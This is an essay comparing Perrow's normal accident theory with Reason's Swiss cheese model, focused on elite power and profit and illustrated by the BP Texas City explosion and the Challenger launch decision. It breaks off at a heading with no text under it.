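# Power, Profit and Elite Interests in Charles Perrow's Account of Accidents

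## Two explanations of disaster and the question of power

Normal accident theory is a sociological account of why some complicated and dangerous technologies, such as nuclear power plants, fail even when the people who run them are careful. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. In the same decade James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, began to develop what safety managers now call the Swiss cheese model of accidents. Both men objected to the habit of blaming the nearest operator. Perrow looked at the design of the whole system and, increasingly, at the executives and officials who build such systems and gain from them, while Reason looked at management decisions that leave hidden weaknesses.

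These explanations call for different remedies. If a system's design makes accidents inevitable, the remedy is to redesign or close the system. If accidents come from hidden weaknesses, the remedy is better inspection and reporting. But if the people at the top knowingly run risks for profit, better reporting will not tell them anything new.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow started from the fact that designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail sometimes, so engineers add backups and alarms. Trouble begins when two or more small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. In the enlarged edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) calls a system's tendency to allow such interactions "interactive complexity" and treats it as a property of the whole system rather than of any single part or operator. It is high where unrelated equipment sits close together, where one component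 serves several others, and where operators must infer the state of the plant from indirect readings.

The second property is tight coupling, or the absence of slack. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast and cannot be delayed, the steps follow a fixed order, and only one method produces the result. People can often improvise a recovery in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one the designers must have planned it beforehand.

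A system can have one property without the other. In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow (2001) gives the dam as an example of tight coupling with simple, "linear" interactions, because when it fails, a component has broken and everyone can understand how. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Perrow expected normal accidents, also called system accidents, only in systems that are both highly complex and tightly coupled. In such an accident, unforeseen interactions defeat the safeguards and the failure spreads before anyone understands it. By "normal" he meant inevitable rather than frequent, and he compared such accidents to dying, which is normal although each of us does it only once.

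Perrow's model case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could have handled any one of these failures on its own, but together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, which made matters worse. More than half of the core melted. Perrow thought all of it might have melted if someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

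One of the four failures was in a safety device, which illustrates Perrow's point that every backup adds a component with its own ways of failing and its own connections to the rest of the system. He drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who had found that engineers responded to failures in redundant equipment by adding more equipment, which increased complexity. Reorganizing the staff also has limits. Tight coupling requires quick central command, while complex interactions require discretion among the operators closest to the trouble, and Perrow could not find a way to have both. He concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

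Perrow himself presents mixed evidence for the theory. He cites a study by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and supported his theory. He also concedes that the pessimists were wrong about the year 2000. Many computer systems failed when the date changed, but the failures stayed isolated, and the world turned out to be less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

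### Latent conditions and layered defences

Reason studied everyday slips before he studied disasters. In *Good and bad reasons*, their history of his model, Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) recount that he began studying human error after he spooned cat food into a teapot while a hungry cat howled at the door. The disasters of the 1980s and the inquiries that followed then shifted his attention from individuals to organizations.

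Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, separates two kinds of human contribution to an accident. Active failures are errors and violations by people at the controls that cause immediate harm. Latent failures are earlier decisions about design, staffing, maintenance or budgets that cause no harm until something local triggers it. Reason compared them to germs that a body carries for years before it falls ill. He later renamed them latent conditions on the advice of the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, who saw that a decision can create a weakness without being an error.

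Several layers of defence stand between a hazard and its victims. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, famously likens each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, explains that each failed barrier is a necessary but not sufficient cause of the accident, so the accident would not have happened if any one barrier had held.

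Reason drew his evidence from the nuclear industry. In 1985 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, analyzed 180 reports of significant events and identified 387 root causes. Operators initiated only about 8 percent of them, by Reason's estimate, and most of the others came from maintenance or managers' decisions. These classifications are the industry's own and cover mishaps at nuclear plants rather than disasters in general, but they count against the practice of blaming control-room operators.

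Reason agreed with Perrow more than later quarrels suggest. He cited *Normal Accidents* for the view that complex, tightly coupled systems hold more latent failures, and he granted that layers of defence make a plant opaque to the people who run it. But he thought safety specialists could find and neutralize latent failures before an accident, so he did not conclude, as Perrow did, that some systems should be closed.

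Reason gave senior managers a large role in this account, writing that the higher a person's position, the greater the opportunity to create latent failures. Executives divide money, people and time between production and safety, and in the short run they tend to favor production. But he called what goes wrong at the top "errors". He argued that fallible decisions are inevitable and that the task is to catch their consequences in time. He classed deliberate rule-breaking as an active failure, a category he associated mainly with the front line.

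Reason did, however, allow for knowing misconduct. Following the sociologist Ron Westrum, he described "pathological" organizations, which habitually sacrifice safety to productivity and get around safety regulations. He also listed punishing or dismissing whistleblowers among the ways organizations deny bad news. But he did not ask who inside such an organization gains from the misconduct or what allows them to continue.

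### Perrow's two claims about power

Perrow had studied power long before he studied accidents. His textbook *Complex Organizations* first appeared in 1972, and by its 1986 edition he was arguing for a power analysis of both life inside organizations and their role in society. A review of the book, *Theorizing about organizations*, quotes his definition of power as the ability of persons or groups to extract valued outputs for themselves from a system in which other people want the same outputs or would prefer to put their effort into something else. On this view, an organization is a tool some people use to control what others do and produce.

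In *Getting to Catastrophe*, a short essay on his own career, Perrow (2012) recalls that when someone asked him in 1979 for a position paper on the Three Mile Island accident, he quickly decided "something other than power was at work here". Normal accident theory therefore began as an exception to his usual way of explaining organizations. Power returned to his work on accidents in two claims that readers easily confuse.

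One claim is that elites, meaning the people who head corporations, government and the military, decide which dangerous systems exist and who bears the risk. Perrow already makes this claim in the main text of *Normal Accidents*, where he attacks professional risk assessors for ignoring the difference between a risk that a firm imposes for profit and one that a skier accepts for pleasure. He adds that social classes do not share the risks equally. The 2001 article gives an example from finance. A large reinsurance company (one that insures other insurers) found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by judging properties well. It cut back its inspectors and took on riskier properties, and the public suffered more fires and explosions. Perrow also suggests that elites keep building risky systems partly because catastrophes are hard to produce. A gas cloud kills thousands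 only if the wind is right and an unwarned population is nearby, and most of the time one of these conditions is missing.

This claim is compatible with normal accidents. A board may order a plant that nobody can run safely forever, and everyone on site may do their best until it fails.

The other claim is that most disasters are not normal accidents, because the people in charge did not try to be safe. In his 2012 essay, Perrow defined a normal accident as one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe" but unexpected interactions still bring the system down. He said this did not describe the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl reactor explosion, the Exxon Valdez oil spill, BP's spill in the Gulf of Mexico or the meltdowns at Fukushima. His best evidence concerned Fukushima. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had just admitted that it had chosen to ignore warnings about earthquakes and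 tsunamis, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly. Perrow wrote that complexity and coupling aided such disasters but did not cause them. Others had taken the same events as proof of his theory. *Normal Accidents* (2000), a review in MIT Technology Review, said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez had perfectly borne out his warnings about complexity and coupling.

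The two claims need different evidence. The claim about elites requires showing who approved a system, who profits from it and who lives next to it. The claim about effort requires showing what the people in charge knew and what they did about it. The first claim may be entirely true of a company even if the second is false. The claim about effort also varies in severity. In 2001 Perrow attributed Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez to large mistakes by designers, managers and workers alike, whereas in 2012 he wrote of management failures. In neither case was he alleging a knowing choice, for which he used the separate term "executive failure".

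### The tension in Perrow's theory

The claim about effort creates a problem for Perrow's theory. *Normal Accidents* defines an accident as normal because of the characteristics of the system, regardless of how hard people tried to prevent it. By 2012, Perrow's definition included effort. Under that definition, his founding case, Three Mile Island, does not qualify as a normal accident, because he had written in 2001 that people at all levels of the company there "did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents".

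In the same passage, Perrow argued that an accident was bound to come eventually even if the company had tried hard. With this argument, the theory survives as a statement about a type of system, but it no longer explains why this plant failed when it did. The argument also applies to Chernobyl and Bhopal, because Perrow's own chart puts nuclear and chemical plants in the same complex, tightly coupled corner. If neglect rules out Chernobyl as a normal accident, it is hard to see why it does not rule out Three Mile Island. The most plausible reply draws a reasonable distinction, though one of degree, between the small failures that interacted in baffling ways at Three Mile Island and the large, avoidable mistakes elsewhere.

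Production pressure blurs the line further. Perrow held that the purest system accident happens without it, but also that it multiplies the small failures from which system accidents arise, so an executive who cuts maintenance makes even a genuine normal accident more likely. In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, the blogger Jason Collins notices the same ambivalence, remarking on how much of his book Perrow spends on management error and production pressures, given his thesis that better organization cannot eliminate these accidents.

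Hindsight is another problem. In 2001 Perrow described a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe shortly before it leaked gas. When they returned after the leak, they found "an accident waiting to happen". Perrow told the story to show how judgment changes after the event, but in 2012 he himself applied the phrase to Fukushima and the other disasters on his list. He had also complained that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident never look at the plants that had A and B and no accident. The same complaint applies to ignored warnings. Managers of hazardous plants presumably receive many warnings, so an ignored one is little evidence of cause until someone has checked how often other firms ignored similar warnings without harm. TEPCO's admission is better evidence than most, since it came from the company itself and concerned the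 hazard that struck.

### Did Perrow criticize Reason?

Perrow's texts give little direct support for treating him and Reason as opponents, with Perrow writing about power and Reason leaving it out. Neither the 2001 article, including its bibliography, nor the 2012 essay mentions Reason. Perrow instead names high-reliability theory as the rival. This is the work of Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others on organizations that do dangerous work with very few errors, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. These researchers attributed the low error rates to training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level.

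In the 1999 afterword, Perrow objects to work that treats safety as a matter of technique and management, and that rarely asks how important efficiency should be in a risky system or "who has the power to impose those goals". He also warns against substituting culture for power when he discusses the Challenger launch. The first objection would fit much of Reason's writing, though this doesn't show that Perrow was aiming it at Reason. Reason did have some sympathy with the school Perrow opposed. He closed his 1990 paper with an admiring account of La Porte's studies and wondered whether one could "bottle" the ingredients.

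Silbey (2009) later drew this contrast in *Taming Prometheus*, a review of the literature on safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that many writers see as both the cause of accidents and the cure. She counted Perrow among the sceptics. She quoted Reason's 1997 claim that a good safety culture drives an organization toward safety whatever its leaders' personality or "current commercial concerns". In the writing that promotes safety culture, she found hardly any reference to power, conflicting interests or inequality, and she argued that talk of culture often shifts responsibility onto the lowest-ranking workers. The first criticism applies to Reason, because by claiming that culture can work regardless of commercial concerns, he assumes away the conflict that interested Perrow. The second applies poorly to Reason, who had spent years telling investigators to look further up the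 organization.

Most of the debate over Reason's model has not been about power. Larouzee and Le Coze sort the published objections into those that call the model too linear and those that call it too generic. Hopkins, defending Reason against the safety theorists Nancy Leveson and Sidney Dekker, replies that Reason insisted on tracing human errors back to organizational failures. Hopkins adds that because every accident has an endless number of necessary causes, it makes sense to concentrate on those that somebody can control. This is sound advice on prevention, but it does not address whether the people who could control a cause want to do so.

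The two accounts disagree about what happened to the bad news, and documents can sometimes settle the question. Reason wrote that "filters" shield decision makers from it, and that the safety information they do receive is so sparse and ambiguous that they misread it. If he is right, an inquiry should usually find that executives did not know about the danger or did not understand it. If the strong form of Perrow's claim about effort is right, the inquiry should find that a clear warning reached people with the authority to act, and that they put output first. After a true normal accident, there should be no usable warning to find. Cases in which executives arranged not to hear bad news are harder to classify. Their ignorance is real, but they used their power to produce it, so the inquiry needs to establish who set up the filter and why.

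## BP's Texas City refinery: production against protection

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Investigators later obtained emails, audits and budget papers exchanged between the refinery and BP's head office in London. These records can be used to trace who at each level of the company had been told about the refinery's safety problems. This section draws mainly on *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The board's staff reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews.

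### How the tower overflowed

The accident began in a unit that BP was restarting after maintenance. Its 170-foot distillation tower separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. The startup procedure called for six or seven feet of liquid at the bottom of the tower, and the level gauge measured only the lowest nine feet.

During the night, operators filled the tower beyond the gauge's range. They commonly did this because they feared that the level would drop during startup and damage the furnace. One high-level alarm sounded, but nobody noticed that a backup alarm had failed. The operator who had filled the tower went home early and left a vague one-line entry in the log. In the morning, shift directors left a meeting understanding that the startup would not go ahead because the storage tanks seemed to be full, but nobody told the crew.

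The day shift began pumping again shortly before 10 a.m. The control-room operator believed he had orders not to send the heavy product to storage, so he closed the valve that lets liquid out of the tower. The one supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and BP sent no qualified replacement. Liquid flowed in for more than three hours while almost none flowed out. The faulty gauge showed the level falling slowly to just under eight feet when the tower held 158 feet of liquid.

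At about 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top into a pipe, and its weight forced open three relief valves. About 52,000 gallons poured out in six minutes, much of it into a "blowdown drum", a vessel of 1950s design with a stack open to the air. The drum filled, and a geyser of flammable liquid shot from the stack. An idling diesel pickup 25 feet away probably ignited the vapor. All 15 people killed were contractors who did not need to be there for the startup. They were working in or near office trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

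Parts of the accident resemble Three Mile Island, since several small faults coincided and the instruments gave operators false readings. But Perrow's normal accidents are unforeseen, whereas engineers at Texas City had seen this combination before and the refinery had records of it. In 1994 another tower in the same unit had overfilled while its gauge was faulty, and released vapor through the blowdown stack. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid level in the tower involved had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups.

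### Budget cuts and warnings

Several of the morning's failures trace back to decisions about money. The control-room operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was running three units alone. In 1999 managers had merged two control-room posts into one, and they never fully carried out a 2001 recommendation to add a second operator for startups. They had cut the training department from 28 people to eight and turned down simulators because of the cost. Supervisors knew the gauge needed repair but decided the maintenance schedule left no time for it.

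The stack had a similar history. A flare system with a large enough drum would have caught the liquid and burned the vapor, and engineers had proposed replacing such stacks several times since 1991. In 2002, contractors designing a flare line for a neighboring unit asked whether it should also be large enough to serve this unit. Leaving out the extra capacity would save $150,000, and the refinery manager told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". The explosion caused losses of more than $1.5 billion.

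Cost cutting at Texas City began under Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999. Maintenance spending fell by 41 percent over the 1990s. After the merger, BP's group chief executive set a target of cutting costs to at least 25 percent below their 1998 level by 2001, and the head of refining told his executives to treat it as a directive. The leader of one BP refinery thought the cut was unsafe and refused to make it in full. Texas City complied, cutting its fixed costs by 23 percent in a year.

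From 2002 on, BP's own staff and consultants warned about the results:

| Date | Warning | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | A study ordered by the site's new director counts over 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and raises "serious concerns" about a major incident | Refinery managers and London executives |
| October 2002 | A follow-up analysis links the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending | Refinery managers and group managers |
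| September 2003 | Auditors find equipment in poor condition and budgets too small for the known risks | The site's director; auditors in London review the findings in 2004 |
| August–September 2004 | Process safety staff attribute $136 million, over 90 percent of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year, to Texas City | Refinery managers; the group's refining leaders hear that the site is "high risk" |
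| January–February 2005 | Consultants from the Telos Group survey 1,080 employees and find an "exceptional degree of fear" of catastrophe | Refinery managers, then two vice presidents for refining |
| March 15, 2005 | The refinery's safety plan warns that the site will probably "kill someone" within 12 to 18 months | Refinery managers |

The last entry is the most chilling but the least informative as a forecast. Texas City had lost 23 workers in 30 years, about one every 16 months, so the plan predicted little more than the average. The entry is better evidence of what managers had grown used to. The general complaints in the audits also explain little, because BP's internal auditors found many of the same defects across the company's other businesses. Texas City differed from those businesses in its losses, its leaks and the condition of its equipment.

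The warnings did not raise spending for long. On October 17, 2002, eleven days before the date on the follow-up analysis, the group vice president for refining announced that the business was in financial "crisis mode". Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but a good part of the increase paid for breakdowns. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004. Late that year, group executives asked for another 25 percent cut. The refinery's leader objected that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored. Merritt (2007), who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, testified to Congress that at least one executive member of BP's board had seen audits connecting the lack of investment to the risk of a major accident.

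### Reason's model, step by step

Reason had described this kind of decline years earlier. In his model, production and protection share one budget, so they compete in the short run. They are compatible in the long run, since a plant destroyed in an accident produces nothing.

Managers then tend to favor production, even without bad intent. Reason observed that money spent on output has a fairly certain result, unlike money spent on safety, because luck plays a large part in accidents. News about output also arrives quickly, is easy to interpret and, when good, encourages more of the same. News about safety is intermittent, mostly negative and often misleading, and it may get managers' attention only after people have died. Even then, managers can explain it away by blaming careless operators and pointing to the safety devices they have already installed.

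In his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason described how this imbalance develops over time. A company starts with a comfortable margin of safety. After some quiet years the margin looks like waste, and managers trade it for output by running the plant harder or with fewer people. A minor accident frightens them into restoring some protection. After another quiet period they reduce the margin again, and eventually it is too small to prevent a catastrophe.

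Texas City followed much of this pattern. A decade of cuts passed without a catastrophe. In March 2004 a worn furnace pipe burst and started a fire that cost $30 million. BP's investigators concluded that staff felt intimidated into meeting schedules and budgets. Managers responded with a campaign about following rules, and by the end of the year executives in London were asking for cuts again.

The feedback at Texas City also fits Reason's account. The refinery made over $1 billion in 2004, more than any other BP refinery. It measured safety by its rate of recordable injuries, which mostly reflects falls, cuts and similar mishaps and reveals little about the chance of an explosion. BP's version of the rate also counted a death the same as any other injury. In July 2004 managers reported their best rate ever. Reason had distinguished four loops of safety information. The first carries injury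 and accident reports, and the second comes from watching how workers behave. Texas City had plenty of both, including 48,000 observations of workers in 2004. Reason thought few organizations had the other two loops, which would carry information about latent conditions.

BP's vice president for health and safety in refining told investigators that the executives had considered intervening at Texas City but held back because the injury rate had improved. If true, this supports Reason's model particularly well, because the model predicts that executives will misread such deceptive signals.

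But Texas City did have the loops that Reason thought were rare. The studies and audits of 2002 to 2005 covered worn equipment, poor training and thin budgets, and several of them reached London. BP's policy also required each refinery's leader to send a yearly safety report to the group chief executive, but in practice the reports had come to stop with the refining vice president's staff, who merged them into a summary for the chief executive. The 2004 summary mentioned "real advancements" but omitted the year's three deaths at Texas City.

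Merritt said that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" the safety audits (Claims Journal, 2007). Reason's account depends on their not getting the audits, while Perrow's depends on their failing to respond. The refining executives failed to respond, since they had the findings and still asked for cuts. The documents show that information was filtered before it reached the chief executive and most of the board, but they contain no evidence that anyone designed the filtering to hide the truth.

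### Who decides, who gains and who is in danger

Critics argue that Reason's model leaves out power. In the model, "the organization" weighs output against safety, as though a single party collected the gains and suffered the losses. They say this presents profit-seeking as a neutral problem of balance and omits who sets the budget, who gains from a cut, and whom the cut endangers.

Executives in London set Texas City's budget under rules from BP's board. The board required the chief executive to weigh safety by its effect on long-term shareholder value, and forbade any employee to replace the shareholders' appetite for risk with his own. Shareholders gained from lower costs, as did managers through their bonuses, but the danger fell mostly on other people. Contractors made up all of the dead and 52 of the 66 seriously injured.

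Managers' short tenures divided these interests further. The Telos consultants heard that managers put off spending on equipment because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch". The refinery had had nine managers since 1997. The savings were a terrible decision for BP as a whole, and under Reason's model they can only be explained as a misjudgment. But they could make sense for a manager who expected to leave within a year or two.

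Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, argue that safety science avoids such questions. In their view, its researchers see it as a practical science that helps managers control their surroundings. They therefore recommend commitment from senior management or a shared concern for hazards, and seldom ask who decides what everyone should be concerned about. When researchers do discuss power, they treat it as a possession that can be shared more fairly, for instance by training junior surgeons to question senior ones, even though the juniors still need letters of recommendation from them. Dekker and Nyce want researchers to look instead at how power works through procedures and accepted knowledge, including who gets to call something an error.

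Dekker and Nyce's example of the "just culture" fits Texas City closely. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, describes it as an atmosphere of trust in which people report mistakes freely and know the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Dekker and Nyce reply that managers draw the line. In 2004 the refinery's leader introduced a policy called "Just Culture", along with quicker punishment for breaking rules. Meanwhile managers were skipping safety rules themselves, and they let this startup go ahead without the formal review that would have cleared the trailers. By 2005 the refinery's safety plan listed staff hiding incidents "in fear of consequences" as a key risk. Reason had warned that punishment makes people stop reporting, so the policy contradicted his idea, but it did so in deciding what conduct was unacceptable, which he had left to managers.

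Other parts of their argument fit less well. They complain that surveys of safety culture suppress conflict, yet the Telos survey revealed it, with workers reporting that production and budgets came before everything else. And if power is present in every conversation, it is hard to say who is responsible for a 25 percent cut. The old-fashioned view of power as something executives possess explains more at Texas City, where executives ordered the cut and a subordinate who asked for the money back got less than half.

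### How far back to look

In his later work, Reason answered critics who wanted him to look beyond management by arguing that investigators can trace causes too far. Markets, politics and history affect every company in an industry, including those that have no accidents, so in his view they cannot explain why one company failed. They are also outside any manager's control, so identifying them does not help prevent accidents. Dekker and Nyce note that in his 2008 book he rejected attempts to explain Chernobyl by how the Soviet economy was run, or the loss of the space shuttle Columbia by budgets after the Cold War, because he thought such explanations dilute accountability.

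Reason's first argument is sound, and it echoes Perrow's own complaint about hindsight, but it does not excuse BP's executives. Their budget cut was a specific decision, made by an identifiable person on a known date, and its effects varied because one refinery's leader resisted it and Texas City's did not. Control over the budget also differed between managers. The refinery's leader could do little about the budget set in London, while the executives there could change it at any time. An inquiry that applies Reason's own rule all the way to the top of the company therefore reaches the people Perrow called elites.

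Reason's rule does exclude the reasons such people keep making the same choice. Amoco and BP had different executives but made the same kind of cuts at the refinery. Both relied on comparisons by Solomon Associates, a firm that ranks refineries on cost, staffing and reliability but had no measure of process safety. Its figures showed that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, and in 2004 managers adopted a goal of closing that 25 percent gap. An executive could sincerely take those figures as evidence of waste. This pressure helps explain why replacing the executives might change little, but the rule would set it aside as too remote.

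### Culture, bonuses and reporting lines

BP's own inquiry focused on culture. At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, the company appointed a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Its members included a union official and Nancy Leveson, a critic of Reason. In the opening statement of its report, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that after years without an accident people can "forget to be afraid", which is almost Reason's phrase. Its main criticism, quoted in EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007), was that BP had not made process safety a "core value" at its US refineries.

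MarketWatch (2007) reported that the Baker Panel singled out BP's chief executive, John Browne, for showing less leadership on process safety than on the environment. BP's leaders had been strongly committed to reducing costs, and refinery managers had understood this. Words such as "value" and "commitment" obscure that priority by making the problem sound like a lack of attention.

Andrew Hopkins, the sociologist who defended Reason against Leveson and Dekker, wrote a book about Texas City, *Failure to Learn* (2008). He argues that a company's culture follows from what its top managers pay attention to, measure and fund, a view the U.S. Chemical Safety Board adopted. Under BP's bonus plan, cost categories made up 50 percent of the bonus and safety 10 percent, and the only safety measure in 2003 and 2004 was the injury rate. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader thanked his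 supervisors for safety efforts that had persuaded a vice president to raise everyone's bonus.

Until 2003, the bonus formula included the share of process safety tasks that the refinery completed on time. BP then dropped this measure, and the share fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager linked the decline to the change in the formula. Budgets were also tight in those years, so the change may not fully explain the decline.

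Reporting lines also mattered. Amoco's central process safety group had reported to a senior vice president. BP broke it up after the merger, which saved money. According to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, the refinery's process safety specialists then reported to a health and safety manager who had little interest in their subject. They had no direct line to the site's leader or to the corporate vice president for safety. The article quotes Hopkins's advice to judge what matters to an organization by what it centralizes. BP ran its cost targets from London and left process safety largely to the sites.

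This account of management is also an account of power, because a bonus formula determines whose goals a manager serves and a reporting line determines whose objections the chief executive hears. The remedies it suggests would take some power away from the people who control budgets, but they have two weaknesses. Refining executives in London approved the bonus payments, so the people who would have to change the formula also benefited from it. People can also manipulate any measure that affects their pay. BP's investigators had warned in 2004 that the refinery's incentives might encourage staff to hide mistakes, and a bonus for process safety could do the same.

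Hopkins's work weakens the charge that an account centred on management must leave out power. So does the work of the federal investigators, who used Reason's term "organizational accident" and cited him throughout, but still traced the cuts to London by date and amount. The charge does hold against Reason's model itself, because nothing in it would prompt an investigator to ask who received the bonuses or who sat in the trailers. A less determined team could have applied the model faithfully without looking beyond the refinery.

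Perrow's term "executive failure" is harder to justify here. The refining executives knew that the refinery was run-down and that cuts had contributed. No document shows that they knew about this tower, and they may well have believed the injury figures. After the explosion, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, found 301 "willful" violations at the refinery and imposed a $21 million fine, then the largest in its history. But "willful" legally covers both intentional disregard of the law and plain indifference to it, so the finding does not show which applied here. Better evidence would be a record of what the executives told one another when they considered intervening at Texas City and decided against it.

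## The Challenger launch: culture or power

At Texas City, warnings accumulated for years in audits and budget papers, but engineers on the space shuttle Challenger program warned managers about the part that failed the night before the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard, including a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. Perrow and the sociologist Diane Vaughan agree about much of what happened the night before. They disagree about whether the managers used their power to override people who saw the danger, or whether managers and engineers alike had come to see the danger as ordinary.

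### The O-rings and the teleconference

Rubber-like rings called O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters to keep hot gas from escaping. A second ring backed up the first. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama oversaw them. On some earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the first ring, and occasionally the second.

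On January 27, forecasters predicted colder weather for the next morning's launch than at any previous launch. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) describes the emergency teleconference that followed, which linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching, which was unprecedented. NASA managers found errors in the engineers' charts that contradicted their argument, and criticized the analysis more harshly than usual. Thiokol's side then left the line to confer, and its managers reversed the engineers' recommendation. When they came back, they advised NASA to launch. Nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites were expecting a cancellation.

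The engineers believed that cold made the rings more dangerous, but they told investigators afterwards that they "didn't have the data to convince NASA". They did have the data, but nobody had charted it before the teleconference. Two investigators for the presidential commission, neither an engineer, later compared temperature with booster damage for every launch and found a clear link. According to Vaughan, all but one of the Thiokol engineers left the call expecting further damage to the boosters but no catastrophe, and the engineer who did fear a catastrophe had not spoken.

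NASA's most senior managers did not hear about the dispute. According to Allinson (1998), they later testified under oath that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about it. Allinson's paper, *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, is a hostile review of Vaughan's book on the disaster.

### How the danger came to look normal

The commission blamed flawed decision making and reported that NASA managers had broken rules about passing safety concerns upward. The press portrayed the managers as knowingly gambling to stay on schedule. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she believed this at first and chose Challenger as an example of misconduct for a book that would also cover corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked three of the most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures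 and found that the managers had followed the rules. She abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onward, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

She called what she found the "normalization of deviance". Engineers had predicted that the boosters would perform without such damage. When damage appeared, they treated it as a heightened risk, looked for a cause specific to that flight, fixed it, and ran tests to show that the joint could tolerate what had happened. They then classified the joint as an "Acceptable Risk", an official NASA category, and recommended flying. Most flights came back with no damage, which seemed to confirm the analysis. When damage recurred, engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with their original prediction.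 Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives an example of these repairs, a heat-resistant putty that engineers added as an extra sealant. They could not take readings from the rings in flight, so a safe return was their main evidence that a repair had worked.

Vaughan argues that no single step looked reckless. The damage came irregularly and in small increments, in a new kind of vehicle that everyone expected to need repairs. The group therefore lacked the strong signal it would have had if damage had appeared on every flight or had suddenly become much worse.

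The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, thought the reasoning was bad even on its own terms. Allinson recounts his reply to the claim that the rings had a safety margin of three. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, Feynman said, the bridge has no safety margin, because its designers meant the beam not to crack at all. He was equally scathing about NASA management's estimate that one launch in 100,000 would end in a crash, when the shuttle's record suggested a rate nearer one in 100. These criticisms count against the engineering, but they are compatible with Vaughan's account, since people can reason badly in formal reviews without hiding anything.

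Vaughan adds two reasons why the belief survived. One is what she calls the "culture of production". NASA had kept its demand for rigorous numbers from the Apollo moon program, but it had also grown concerned about cost and schedule and had added many procedures. Concern about cost discouraged engineers from halting flights for lengthy tests, while following every procedure reassured them that their conclusions were sound.

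The other is "structural secrecy", her term for how the ordinary division of labor hides what one group knows from everyone else. The shuttle had 60 million parts. Reviewers outside the booster group were supposed to attack its conclusions, and did, but they could challenge only the analysis the group gave them.

She finds the same habits in the teleconference. Expensive launch preparations would begin at midnight, so Thiokol's engineers set themselves a deadline. They divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together, so the errors got through. Some people with useful information kept quiet because they had not worked on the boosters recently or thought it was not their place to speak.

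### The case against cold calculation

Vaughan's main target is the "amoral calculator", a manager who breaks the law whenever the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty. She thinks scholars and regulators assume managers act this way far more often than they find evidence of it. She cites the criminologist Peter Grabosky, who studied 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found evidence in only two that anyone had carefully weighed costs and benefits. She argues that NASA managers broke no rules about the boosters and expected the launch to bring benefits. A disaster would have defeated their own purposes.

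Another of her examples supports her argument less well. The executives in a price-fixing conspiracy among makers of heavy electrical equipment were following the norms of their industry and did not see themselves as deviant, but they knew they were breaking the law. Normalization can therefore make people comfortable with conduct they know is illegal, so finding it in an organization does not show that the people there were innocent.

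In his *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, Meiksins (1997) accepts most of Vaughan's case but makes a related objection. Vaughan concedes that normalization can assist misconduct in other organizations, so he asks why it could not have done so in this case. He sees no clear evidence that anyone used the rules as cover, but he thinks her argument too often comes down to insisting that people followed the rules, which assumes part of what she needs to prove. He also notes that she had much less access to events inside Thiokol than inside NASA. Thiokol's engineers may have been more worried before January 1986 than NASA's files suggest.

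### The argument of the 1999 afterword

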